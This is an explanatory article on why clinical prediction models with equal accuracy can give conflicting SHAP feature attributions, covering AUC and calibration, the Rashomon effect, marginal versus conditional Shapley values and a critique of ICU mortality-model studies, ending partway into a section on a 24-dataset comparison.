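# Why equal accuracy does not certify a model's explanation: feature attributions compared across models that tie on performance

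## Accuracy, feature attributions and what a performance tie means

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate a risk, such as that of death in hospital or of a malignant tumour. Some models are simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, which is little more than a list of weights, one for each measurement, or feature. Others, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees, are too complex for a clinician to understand directly. Developers therefore often publish a post-hoc explanation with the model, an account of its predictions that a separate method computes after training. A common kind is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one patient's prediction (a local attribution) or in the model's behaviour over all patients (a global attribution).

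If several models predict equally well but their feature attributions differ, good performance does not show that any one of them has found the features that matter. Such disagreement is possible because of the way performance measures work. How often it happens, and how badly the attributions disagree, are empirical questions.

### What accuracy, AUC and calibration measure

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) worked through 32 performance measures on one example. Their model, ADNEX, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

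Accuracy is the share of patients a model classifies correctly, so calculating it requires a threshold that turns risks into classes. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours as high risk, and 20 malignant and 296 benign tumours as low risk. Its accuracy was (414 + 296) / 894, or 0.79. Accuracy changes with the threshold and with how common the outcome is. If one patient in five dies, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is 80% accurate.

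The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It compares every woman with a malignant tumour to every woman with a benign one, here 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the woman with the malignant tumour has the higher predicted risk, one half if the risks are equal and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average score. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then come near the threshold for advanced surgery.

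Such a division would ruin calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest check of calibration compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX did less well on this check, with 23% more malignant tumours than its predicted risks implied. Stricter checks compare risk and frequency among patients with similar predicted risks. The strictest requires a match at every combination of feature values, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

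An analyst can compute AUC and calibration from the predicted risks and the outcomes alone, while accuracy also requires a threshold. None of these calculations uses the features or the model's weights or trees. Two models that give every patient the same risk therefore have the same accuracy, AUC and calibration, even if they calculate that risk differently.

### When two models tie

A performance tie can mean that the performance of two models differs by less than a stated tolerance, or that a stated test detects no difference. Under the first definition, an analyst might decide in advance that a gap of 0.01 in AUC has no clinical importance. The second definition requires a way to distinguish a real gap from sampling variation.

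For AUCs the usual tool is DeLong's test. Its setting is paired: both models score the same patients, and a patient who is hard for one is often hard for the other, so the two AUCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The test takes this into account. For each patient with the disease, it computes the share of disease-free patients who have a lower score, once under each model, and for each disease-free patient the mirror image. The spread of these shares over patients yields a variance for each AUC, and the way they move together yields a covariance (the description of *StAR*, a tool for comparing ROC curves, sets out the formulas). The test statistic is then

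z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 Cov),

and a value beyond about ±1.96 counts as a difference at the 5% level. *pROC*, a package for the R language, also offers a bootstrap: it redraws the patients with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and uses the spread of the resulting AUC differences as the standard error.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, stress that DeLong's test compares two models that are already trained and fixed, on a common set of patients independent of the training data. Researchers often apply tests of this kind to cross-validation instead, where each patient is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated this practice for pairs of models with equal expected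 performance. On one dataset, DeLong's test falsely indicated a difference in 21% of cases after a single ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after thirty repetitions, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Of 1,875 studies in high-impact journals that compared models, 1,008 did not clearly apply a test or report confidence intervals.

A non-significant difference does not show that two models perform equally, since few differences reach significance on a small test set. If the confidence interval for the AUC difference runs from −0.06 to 0.08, the data are compatible with both no gap and a large one. A tie is convincing when the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

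Even then, the tie is in a summary over many patients, and the two models may give quite different predictions for individual patients. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, always with the same six predictors. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights) and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.85. For one patient, the ridge model gave a risk of 0.028 and the other two gave 0.011 and 0.012, so only the ridge model's estimate was above the 0.02 threshold for suspecting a clot. At that threshold, ordinary regression had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.31, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 for the neural network. These figures come from the same patients used to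 fit the models, so the AUCs are probably slightly too high, but this hardly weakens the comparison between models.

Models can match at three levels. They can tie on AUC, put the same patients in the same class (label agreement), or give each patient the same risk (score agreement). When models only tie on AUC, a difference between their attributions is partly to be expected, because the attributions explain different predictions. A difference that persists under score agreement is more troubling.

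### Breiman's equations and the Rashomon set

The observation that equally good models can rest on different variables is older than the current explanation methods. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts and give very different accounts of what happened. His plainest case is a linear regression with 30 candidate variables, from which an analyst wants the best equation with five. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1.0% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations:

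y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

The top and bottom equations share one variable, x₈, with weights of −0.6 and −13.2. The middle equation shares no variables with either. Breiman attached no dataset to the equations, so they only illustrate the effect. In his own experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician who fits a model to learn how the data arose cannot determine which of the good models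 generated them.

Breiman's medical example is more instructive than the equations because it shows both that a more accurate model can identify more useful variables and that equally accurate models can rely on different ones. The data cover 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died, and 19 variables that he identifies only by number. Predicting survival for everybody is wrong for 20.6% of the patients. Logistic regression reduced the error to 17.4%, and its largest standardised weights belonged to variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everybody. A random forest, which lets many randomised decision trees vote, had an error of 12.3%. Breiman measured how much the forest depended on each variable using permutation importance, which is the rise in error when that variable's values are shuffled among patients the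 tree has not seen. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better, because they were highly correlated and could substitute for each other.

Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. His example gives this modest support. The less accurate model picked out variables 7 and 11, which predict badly, but the gap between the two models comes to only about eight of the 155 patients. The forest on variable 12 and the forest on variable 17, however, are tied, and permutation importance for either one gives all the credit to a variable that the other does not contain. The difference in accuracy was a reason to doubt variables 7 and 11, but accuracy can't be used to choose between 12 and 17.

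The same pair explains an older puzzle in these data. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron drew 500 random resamples of the patients and repeated the variable selection in each. None of the four variables from the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, and they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman noticed that one or other of the pair appeared in seven of the ten resamples they printed, so although the selected variables changed, most of these selections still included what the pair jointly measured.

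Later authors turned the effect into a definition. The Rashomon set of a model family F (all linear models, for instance, or all neural networks of a certain design) is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where L is the average loss, a measure of prediction error, f* is the best model in the family and ε is the tolerance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, credit this version to a 2019 paper by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which also proposed model class reliance, a range for how much good models depend on a feature. Nobody knows the loss over the whole population, so in practice researchers use a validation set. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, set ε at 0.05 for models that predict the actions of vehicles, and took this to mean at least 95% of the best model's performance.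 All of their 100 boosted-tree models qualified, and 32 of their 116 graph neural networks. Their tolerance is relative and the one in the formula is absolute, which is the sort of detail that decides how large a set turns out to be.

A Rashomon set contains models from a single family, whereas a tie can also occur between models from different families, such as a logistic regression and a neural network. A large set does not necessarily mean that its models disagree much, so counting good models cannot replace comparing their explanations. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the order of the training data, but the models in those smaller sets disagreed more in their predictions.

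### How SHAP divides a prediction

Most such comparisons need a fixed rule for assigning credit. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from game theory. The features are the players, and the payout is the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. With M features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

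φ_j = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when j arrives, and average this over all possible orders of arrival. With three features there are four sets to consider. The change counts with weight 1/3 when j arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other feature is already there, and 1/3 when j arrives last. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the properties that single out this rule. The values add up exactly to the payout, features that contribute equally get equal values, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. The values also combine linearly, so the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

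The formula does not specify how to treat an unknown feature, and there are two main ways to do it. The marginal version (sometimes called interventional) fills in the missing features with values from other patients, regardless of the known features. The conditional version (or observational) uses only values that are consistent with the known features. If urea is high, for example, it fills in creatinine values typical of patients with high urea. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but their general-purpose estimator assumes that the features are independent, so in effect it computes the marginal version.

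For a linear model the marginal version has a simple form. Let f(x) = b + Σ w_i x_i. Known features contribute their actual values and unknown ones their averages, so

v(S) = b + Σ (i in S) w_i x_i + Σ (i not in S) w_i E[X_i].

When feature j joins S, a single term changes: w_j E[X_j] drops out and w_j x_j replaces it. The difference is w_j(x_j − E[X_j]), and it is the same for every S. Since the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, the average of this constant is the constant itself:

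φ_j = w_j(x_j − E[X_j]).

The derivation needs the version of SHAP that ignores correlation between features. Under the conditional version, learning the urea value also shifts the expected creatinine. The change from adding feature j then depends on which features were added before it, so the terms no longer cancel. If the features are independent, the two versions coincide. Aas and colleagues prove the result for this case.

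Other methods assign credit differently. Permutation importance, as used in Breiman's random forests, is a global measure based on prediction error. LIME is local. It generates variations on one patient's data and fits a simple linear model to the predictions for them, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original. Aas and colleagues note that LIME therefore explains the difference between a prediction and a local average over similar cases, while Shapley values explain the difference from the overall average. Methods can differ considerably on the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A study of cross-model agreement, meaning how similar the attributions of tied models are, must therefore use the same method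 for every model, or it will confuse disagreement between models with disagreement between methods.

### Identical predictions, opposite attributions

Suppose that a hospital model uses urea, creatinine and age. Urea and creatinine are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood. Put all three features on a standard scale, with mean 0, and suppose that urea and creatinine are equal in every patient. Model A computes the score

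0.8 urea + 0.2 creatinine + 0.5 age.

Model B swaps the first two weights. The two scores differ by 0.6 × (urea − creatinine), which is zero for every patient, so both models give each patient the same score. For a patient with the values 2, 2 and 1, each attribution is the weight times the value, because the means are 0.

| | Urea | Creatinine | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, model A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
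| Rank, model A | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| Attribution, model B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Rank, model B | 3 | 1 | 2 | |

The Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order. Without tied ranks it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here the differences are −2, 2 and 0, the squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. The disagreement is as large as the measure allows. Top-k overlap, another common measure, is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two lists have in common. It is 0 for k = 1, because one list starts with urea and the other with creatinine, and one half for k = 2, because both include age.

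These summaries need careful interpretation. With three features and no ties, ρ can take only four values, and two unrelated rankings would be exactly reversed one time in six. ρ can also change for reasons unrelated to the models' disagreement. If both models gave age a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, age would rank last in both lists and ρ would rise from −1 to 0.5, even though the models would still differ just as much on urea and creatinine.

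The attributions for the two laboratory values sum to 2.0 in both models, so an explanation that reported 2.0 for kidney function and 0.5 for age would be the same for A and B. Aas and colleagues propose summing Shapley values over groups of dependent features in this way. Breiman's pair of variables was similarly steadier than either variable alone.

No amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish the models. If the score, converted to a probability, were each patient's true risk, both models would meet the strictest standard of calibration, but their attributions would still be reversed. The models differ in what they would compute for patients who do not exist. For example, marginal SHAP might combine this patient's urea of 2 with another patient's creatinine of −1. Leaving age aside, model A then gives 1.4 and model B gives −0.4. This difference would matter in practice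 if a drug raised creatinine without changing urea, because patients with mismatched values would start to appear and the models would disagree about them.

The conditional version removes the disagreement. Knowing either laboratory value gives the other, so v is the same for the two models, and urea and creatinine each get 1.0 (age keeps its 0.5 if it is unrelated to them). But with a third model that gave urea a weight of 1 and creatinine a weight of 0, each would still get 1.0, so the explanation would credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features that the model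 uses.

Specialists disagree about which version is right. Aas and colleagues treat conditional values as the true ones and the independence assumption as an error that can make explanations very wrong. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, includes the independence method only for reference and advises against it. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, with marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data. Their position seems stronger for an audit, if only because a hospital that deploys model A has to know what the model does when urea and creatinine diverge. Exact equality between the two features is a simplification, but a general proof covers features that are merely correlated.

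### Four things that "reliable" can mean

Calling an explanation reliable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

An attribution is faithful to a model if it reflects what the model computes. Chen and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then set them to their average values one after another and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which is what we would expect if the marginal ranking puts the features with the largest effect on the output first. In the kidney example, the marginal attributions for A and B are each faithful to their own model, so their disagreement is not a fault in SHAP.

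Exact Shapley values require a sum over all subsets of features, which soon becomes unmanageable, so most software samples the subsets, and two runs on the same model can give different attributions. When Chen and colleagues estimated conditional values 20 times for a small linear model, the estimates did not vary if the features were independent, and they took longer to settle as correlation grew stronger. More computation fixes this problem, but it does not remove the difference between the attributions of models A and B, which come from a closed formula and are the same on every run.

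Finding out whether tied models share an attribution requires obtaining other models that perform as well, applying the same attribution method to each and comparing the results. Tests of faithfulness and repeatability cannot replace this comparison, because they concern a single model. How much the comparison matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for a bug in model A does not need model B. But if a paper relies on model A to report urea as the leading predictor of death, model B matters because it performs equally well and ranks a different predictor first.

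An attribution that correctly describes the model may still not be true of the disease. An attribution of 1.6 to urea does not mean that lowering the patient's urea would lower the risk of death. As Sarpong and Commey put it, most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state these. The true causes are seldom known, so Chen and colleagues used a simulation in which they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and made up a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values were less faithful to the model than marginal values, but ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40, because the model tended to pick one gene out of a correlated group and the conditional values passed some of the credit on to the others. Agreement between tied models would not show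 that a feature is a cause either. If doctors at a hospital order a certain blood test only for patients who already look very ill, every good model trained there may give the test a large share of the credit, even though the test does not cause the deaths.

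## Four hospital mortality models with similar accuracy

The kidney example compared two invented models. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison on real patients in an early clinical study, *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*. They trained four models to predict death in hospital from the same measurements, then compared the models' SHAP values with each other and with medical knowledge.

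The patients come from the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which covers more than 200,000 stays in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. Stenwig and colleagues kept adults with a single stay of at least 24 hours and complete basic data. Of these patients, 10.2% died in hospital. Every model was trained on the same 75% of the patients and tested on the other 25%.

The features are close to those of APACHE IV, an established severity score that also predicts the risk of death in hospital. They include age, admission diagnosis, chronic diseases, whether the patient was on a ventilator, and a set of vital signs and laboratory values. For each vital sign or laboratory value, the models use only the reading from the first 24 hours that is furthest from a reference value.

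Two of the four models, a random forest and AdaBoost, are ensembles of decision trees. AdaBoost trains its trees in sequence so that each corrects the mistakes of the one before. The other two models are logistic regression and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats the features as unrelated to each other both among the patients who died and among the survivors.

### A loose tie

| Model | AUC | Confidence interval |
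|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | 0.865 to 0.877 |
| AdaBoost | 0.863 | 0.857 to 0.869 |
| APACHE IV | 0.860 | 0.854 to 0.867 |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | 0.849 to 0.862 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | 0.810 to 0.823 |

Stenwig and colleagues overstate the similarity of their models when they conclude from overlapping intervals that the models have comparable discriminative ability. The intervals of the random forest and the logistic regression do not overlap, and naive Bayes is clearly worse than every other model in the table. With a tolerance of 0.01, AdaBoost ties with both the random forest and the logistic regression, but those two do not tie with each other because they are 0.016 apart.

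Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two models are equally accurate, because a paired test such as DeLong's would be more sensitive. If these are 95% intervals, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.003. The closest pair, the random forest and AdaBoost, differ by 0.008, which gives a z of about 1.9 if the two AUCs are treated as independent. A correlation slightly above 0.1 would raise z past the 5% significance threshold of 1.96, and the correlation is probably much stronger because both models are tree ensembles tested on the same patients. The intervals may also be about 20% too wide, since each bootstrap sample was only 70% of the size of the test set. Even these two models therefore probably differ detectably, although the gap may have no clinical importance.

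Later work on the same outcome suggests that tree ensembles and logistic regressions do not always tie. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) trained both kinds of model on MIMIC-IV, another large intensive care database, with a tolerance of 0.02 in AUC set in advance. The logistic regression's AUC was 0.0488 below that of the best candidate model, so Adu Bonsu reports the disagreement between the two as a fact about that pair and draws no conclusion about the Rashomon set. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, also based on MIMIC-IV, four tree ensembles had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.803, while logistic regression reached 0.728.

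### Agreement on the leading features

Three of the four models in the 2022 study gave the most importance to the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye opening, speech and movement (a low score means deeper unconsciousness). AdaBoost was the exception, but the coma score, age and ventilation had high importance in all four models. Naive Bayes relied heavily on the carbon dioxide pressure in the blood, which mattered much less in the other three.

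The first place of the coma score depends partly on how the analysts defined the features. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, returned to eICU with logistic regression, AdaBoost and XGBoost, another method that builds trees in sequence. This time they entered the three parts of the coma score separately, and age came first in all three models. In XGBoost, age accounted for 9.6% of the average prediction, and speech, movement and eye opening for 7.7%, 5.8% and 2.6%. The three parts add up to 16.1%, which would probably have put a combined score in first place again. In AdaBoost they add up to at most 11.4%, against 10.6% for age, so there the order is uncertain. (These sums are upper limits, because the parts can pull in different directions for the same patient.)

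The follow-up also found that the three models shared two of their top five features, six of their top ten and eleven of their top fifteen. Stenwig and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the shared features matter clinically and not only for the models' predictions.

However, such a ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, because a feature's importance is its average absolute SHAP value. If a fever adds 0.2 to the predicted risk in one model and subtracts 0.2 in another, it contributes equally to the feature's importance in both. Two models can therefore have identical rankings even when the same features affect their predictions in opposite directions.

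### Temperature and white cell count

Temperature was among the twelve most important features in all four models of the 2022 study. In the random forest, AdaBoost and the logistic regression, temperatures below about 36°C pushed the prediction towards death and higher ones pushed it towards survival. In naive Bayes, temperatures between about 35.5°C and 38°C pushed the prediction slightly towards survival, and those outside this range pushed it towards death, more strongly the further outside they were. Only naive Bayes fits the medical view that a very high temperature is dangerous.

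A high white cell count, often a sign of infection, raised the predicted risk of death in every model. Low counts are also a bad sign, but the models treated them differently. A logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so if high counts raise the predicted risk, low counts must lower it. The two tree ensembles can fit nonlinear relationships, and both treated low counts as harmful to some extent.

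Patient A was young, had a low coma score and a temperature of 40.6°C, and left hospital alive. The fever was the second strongest reason for predicting survival in both the random forest and the logistic regression, but the strongest reason for predicting death in naive Bayes. With a threshold of 0.5, the random forest and naive Bayes both wrongly predicted death, even though the fever had opposite effects on their predictions. AdaBoost and the logistic regression correctly predicted survival.

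Patient B died, as all four models predicted. The patient's low white cell count counted towards survival in the logistic regression and towards death in AdaBoost. All the models gave weight to a high bilirubin level, a sign of liver trouble, and in naive Bayes it alone decided the prediction.

Patient B is better evidence than patient A that models with similar accuracy can give conflicting explanations. AdaBoost and the logistic regression differ by only 0.008 in AUC and put patient B in the same class, but a clinician would draw opposite conclusions about the white cells from their explanations. The contrast over patient A's fever is more striking, but it is between naive Bayes and models that predict clearly better.

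### Why the least accurate model looked most sensible

Stenwig and colleagues write that naive Bayes, which had the lowest AUC, matched medical theory better on both temperature and white cell count. Their plots clearly show this for temperature. The claim is doubtful for white cell count, because they also write that naive Bayes reflected the danger of a low count only very slightly, and that the random forest and AdaBoost reflected it too. Naive Bayes was also not sensible in every case, since it relied on bilirubin alone for patient B.

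The shape of the temperature curve may owe more to the form of the model than to anything it learned about fever. The usual version of naive Bayes for continuous measurements fits one normal curve to the temperatures of the survivors, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and another to those of the patients who died, with m₁ and s₁. A temperature x then changes the log odds of death by

ln(s₀/s₁) + (x − m₀)²/(2s₀²) − (x − m₁)²/(2s₁²).

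If the temperatures of the patients who died are more spread out, the first square outweighs the second at both extremes, so the curve turns up there. Suppose the survivors had a mean of 36.8°C and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the patients who died had a mean of 36.5°C and a standard deviation of 1.2. Temperatures between about 36.0°C and 38.1°C then reduce the odds of death, and all others increase them. A reading of 40.6°C multiplies the odds by about 150. A logistic regression fitted to temperature alone would lower the odds for the same fever, because the patients who died were colder on average.

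These figures are invented, but they give much the same pattern as the study. They also show that naive Bayes can assign a higher risk to fever even if no feverish patient in the training data died. Very cold patients among the dead would widen the normal curve on both sides, so the model would raise the risk at 40.6°C as well as at 33°C.

The random forest and AdaBoost do not have this constraint, since they can fit whatever shape the data have, and in both models high temperatures pushed predictions towards survival. Perhaps feverish patients in these units did survive more often, for instance because they were younger or had an infection that doctors could treat. The three models would then describe the data correctly but still be a poor guide to what a fever does to a patient. Comparing an attribution with a textbook is a useful check, but here it does not show which model learned more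 from the patients.

### Calibration, scales and missing values

Several features of the design limit the comparison, most seriously the lack of calibration. Stenwig and colleagues deliberately left the models uncalibrated to make their differences easier to see. Among patients to whom the random forest gave a 60% risk, about 30% died. Almost all of AdaBoost's outputs lay between 0.48 and 0.51, although only one patient in ten died. The four models' agreement that patient B would die therefore means only that their outputs, which are on different scales, were all above 0.5.

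The 2023 follow-up measures this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). XGBoost and AdaBoost were practically tied on AUC, at 0.872 and 0.870, but their Brier scores were 0.068 and 0.238. In the sample, 10.5% of patients died, so a rule that gave everyone a risk of 10.5% would have scored about 0.094. AdaBoost did much worse than this rule, and so did logistic regression, at 0.153.

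Poor calibration affects the attributions because SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. If a model's outputs span only 0.03, its SHAP values for nearly every patient sum to less than that. Stenwig and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the size of the values between models, and they compare the shapes of the plots instead. This is reasonable when outputs are stretched by a constant factor, which stretches all the SHAP values equally and doesn't change their signs or ranks. A curved recalibration could change some signs and ranks, though probably not a pattern as broad as the one for temperature.

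Stenwig and colleagues also did not compute the same kind of SHAP value for all four models. They computed exact values for the tree ensembles. For the logistic regression they used a version that allows for correlation between features, and for naive Bayes they used the general-purpose estimator on 1,000 samples. The logistic regression's attribution for white cells may therefore partly reflect other measurements correlated with them. The model's weight for white cells would be a simple check. The naive Bayes values also contain sampling error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents substantial variation between repeated runs of sampling-based estimators on a credit model, with the model and its prediction held fixed. Such error could shift the values for a single patient, but it is unlikely to produce a smooth curve over all temperatures.

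Missing values are another difficulty. The researchers replaced each missing measurement with its average in the training set. In a linear model, a feature at its average value gets a marginal SHAP value of zero. The inspired oxygen level was missing for 73% of patients in the follow-up, so its average importance in a linear model would be about 27% of its importance among the patients who had it. Stenwig and colleagues suggest this as one reason why inspired oxygen, which matters greatly to intensive care staff, reached the top fifteen in only one of their three models. Imputation alone cannot explain why the models disagree, because they all received the same filled-in data. It may contribute, however, because a decision tree can single out patients who have exactly the average value and a linear model cannot. A missing measurement can also be informative, since the follow-up found fewer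 missing values among patients the models predicted would die.

### The same patient, different risks

The models with opposite signs for patients A and B also differed in their predictions. Several 2026 studies measured how large such differences can be when overall performance is similar.

Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models on 22 routine measurements from 4,377 patients with COVID-19 in five Brazilian hospitals, 28.4% of whom died. All five models had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. Between pairs of models, R², the share of the variation in one model's predicted risks that a linear fit to the other's can account for, ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. All five models were right about the same 66.5% of test patients and wrong about the same 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, whether the classification was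 correct depended on which model was used.

Part of this divergence is probably due to differences in how the models spread their predicted risks. The lowest R² was between the random forest, which gave many intermediate risks, and LightGBM, which gave many risks close to 0 or 1. Two models could rank the patients identically and still have a low R² if one gave risks much closer to 0 or 1. The similarity in accuracy also depends on which patients are included. When the researchers trained the models separately in each hospital, the AUCs at one hospital ranged from 0.82 to 0.90.

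Differences of this kind appear even when the same model is retrained. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times and measured the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. They first used simulated patients, whose true risks were known. With 500 training patients, every model had a mean accuracy between 72.4% and 73.8%. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the range was 0.26 wide for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. With 5,000 training patients, the widths fell to 0.08 and 0.15.

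Those runs used a new sample of training patients each time. When Miller and Blume kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the logistic regression gave the same risks on every run if its fitting procedure was deterministic. The two-layer network's risks still varied by 0.14 with 500 training patients. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new data. That seems too strong here, since 0.14 is less than a third of the 0.49 found with new data.

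They repeated the exercise on a trial of patients with heart attacks, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions again varied more than the logistic regression's, mostly for patients at high risk. These patients were far above the treatment threshold of about 0.07, so much of the variation would not have changed a decision. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* similarly reports that models tuned to different performance measures often gave the same patient very different risks, though their classifications agreed for more than 70% of patients. Chance alone could produce that much agreement, since two unrelated rules that each flagged one patient in ten would agree on 82%.

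In the eICU follow-up, Stenwig and colleagues randomly split the data 100 times and retrained their three algorithms each time. This gave each patient an average of 25 rounds of test predictions, to which they added the APACHE IV prediction. For 22.5% of patients, the more common prediction, death or survival, made up less than 90% of the total.

### How a prediction gap becomes an explanation gap

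Miller and Blume warn that an explanation of one trained model may reflect an arbitrary draw from many equally good solutions. They did not measure attributions, but the link follows from the way SHAP values add up. For two models A and B and the same patient x,

Σφ_j(A) − Σφ_j(B) = [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] − [mean of f_A − mean of f_B].

If the two models have the same average prediction, any difference in the patient's risk has to reappear in the attributions.

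In the thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression gave one patient a risk of 0.36, and a random forest gave the same patient 0.03. Suppose that both models had an average prediction of 0.19, the share of patients with a clot. The patient's attributions would then sum to 0.17 in the regression and −0.16 in the forest. With six features, at least one feature's attribution would have to differ by 0.055 or more between the models, however much the explanation method improved.

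Some of the gap between those two models is due to calibration, as the forest tended to overestimate risks. The forest also had a lower AUC (0.81 against 0.84). *Risk prediction for individual patients* argues that calibration matters more than AUC when clinicians quote a risk to a patient. Recalibrating the models would reduce the part of an explanation gap that comes from scale, but it would not remove the whole gap, since Yusufujiang and colleagues found different individual risks even among well-calibrated models.

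For the same patient, the neural network gave a risk of 0.37, only 0.01 more than the regression. If the two models had the same average prediction, the sums of their attributions would differ by no more than 0.01, and any further disagreement would come from how the models use the features. All of the disagreement in the kidney example was of this kind.

Apicella and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity when comparable models differ in their predictions, and decision-basis multiplicity when the models reach the same decision from different features. They study decision-basis multiplicity by comparing attributions only where both models predict the same class. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also holds prediction agreement fixed. Patient B would be included in such a comparison because all four models predicted death. But AdaBoost and the logistic regression still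 gave this patient different scores, so part of the distance between their attributions comes from that difference. The opposite signs for the white cell count are harder to explain by scale alone.

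## Tree, linear and neural models compared on 24 datasets

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, published in March 2026, counted how often models that agree on a label disagree in their explanations across 24 public datasets, which a single case such as patient B cannot show. Its main conclusion is that the model family, which it calls the hypothesis class, determines which features an explanation names, rather than chance differences between training runs. The counts are informative, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

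### Design and main counts

The datasets have between 208 and 45,211 cases and between 4 and 856 features. Three are clinical (diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease), and the largest of these has 768 patients. The researchers trained five models on each dataset with default settings. Four are tree ensembles (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and the fifth is a logistic regression. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use boosting, which means they build their trees in sequence. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds, holding back a fifth of the cases for testing each time, which gave 360 trained models.

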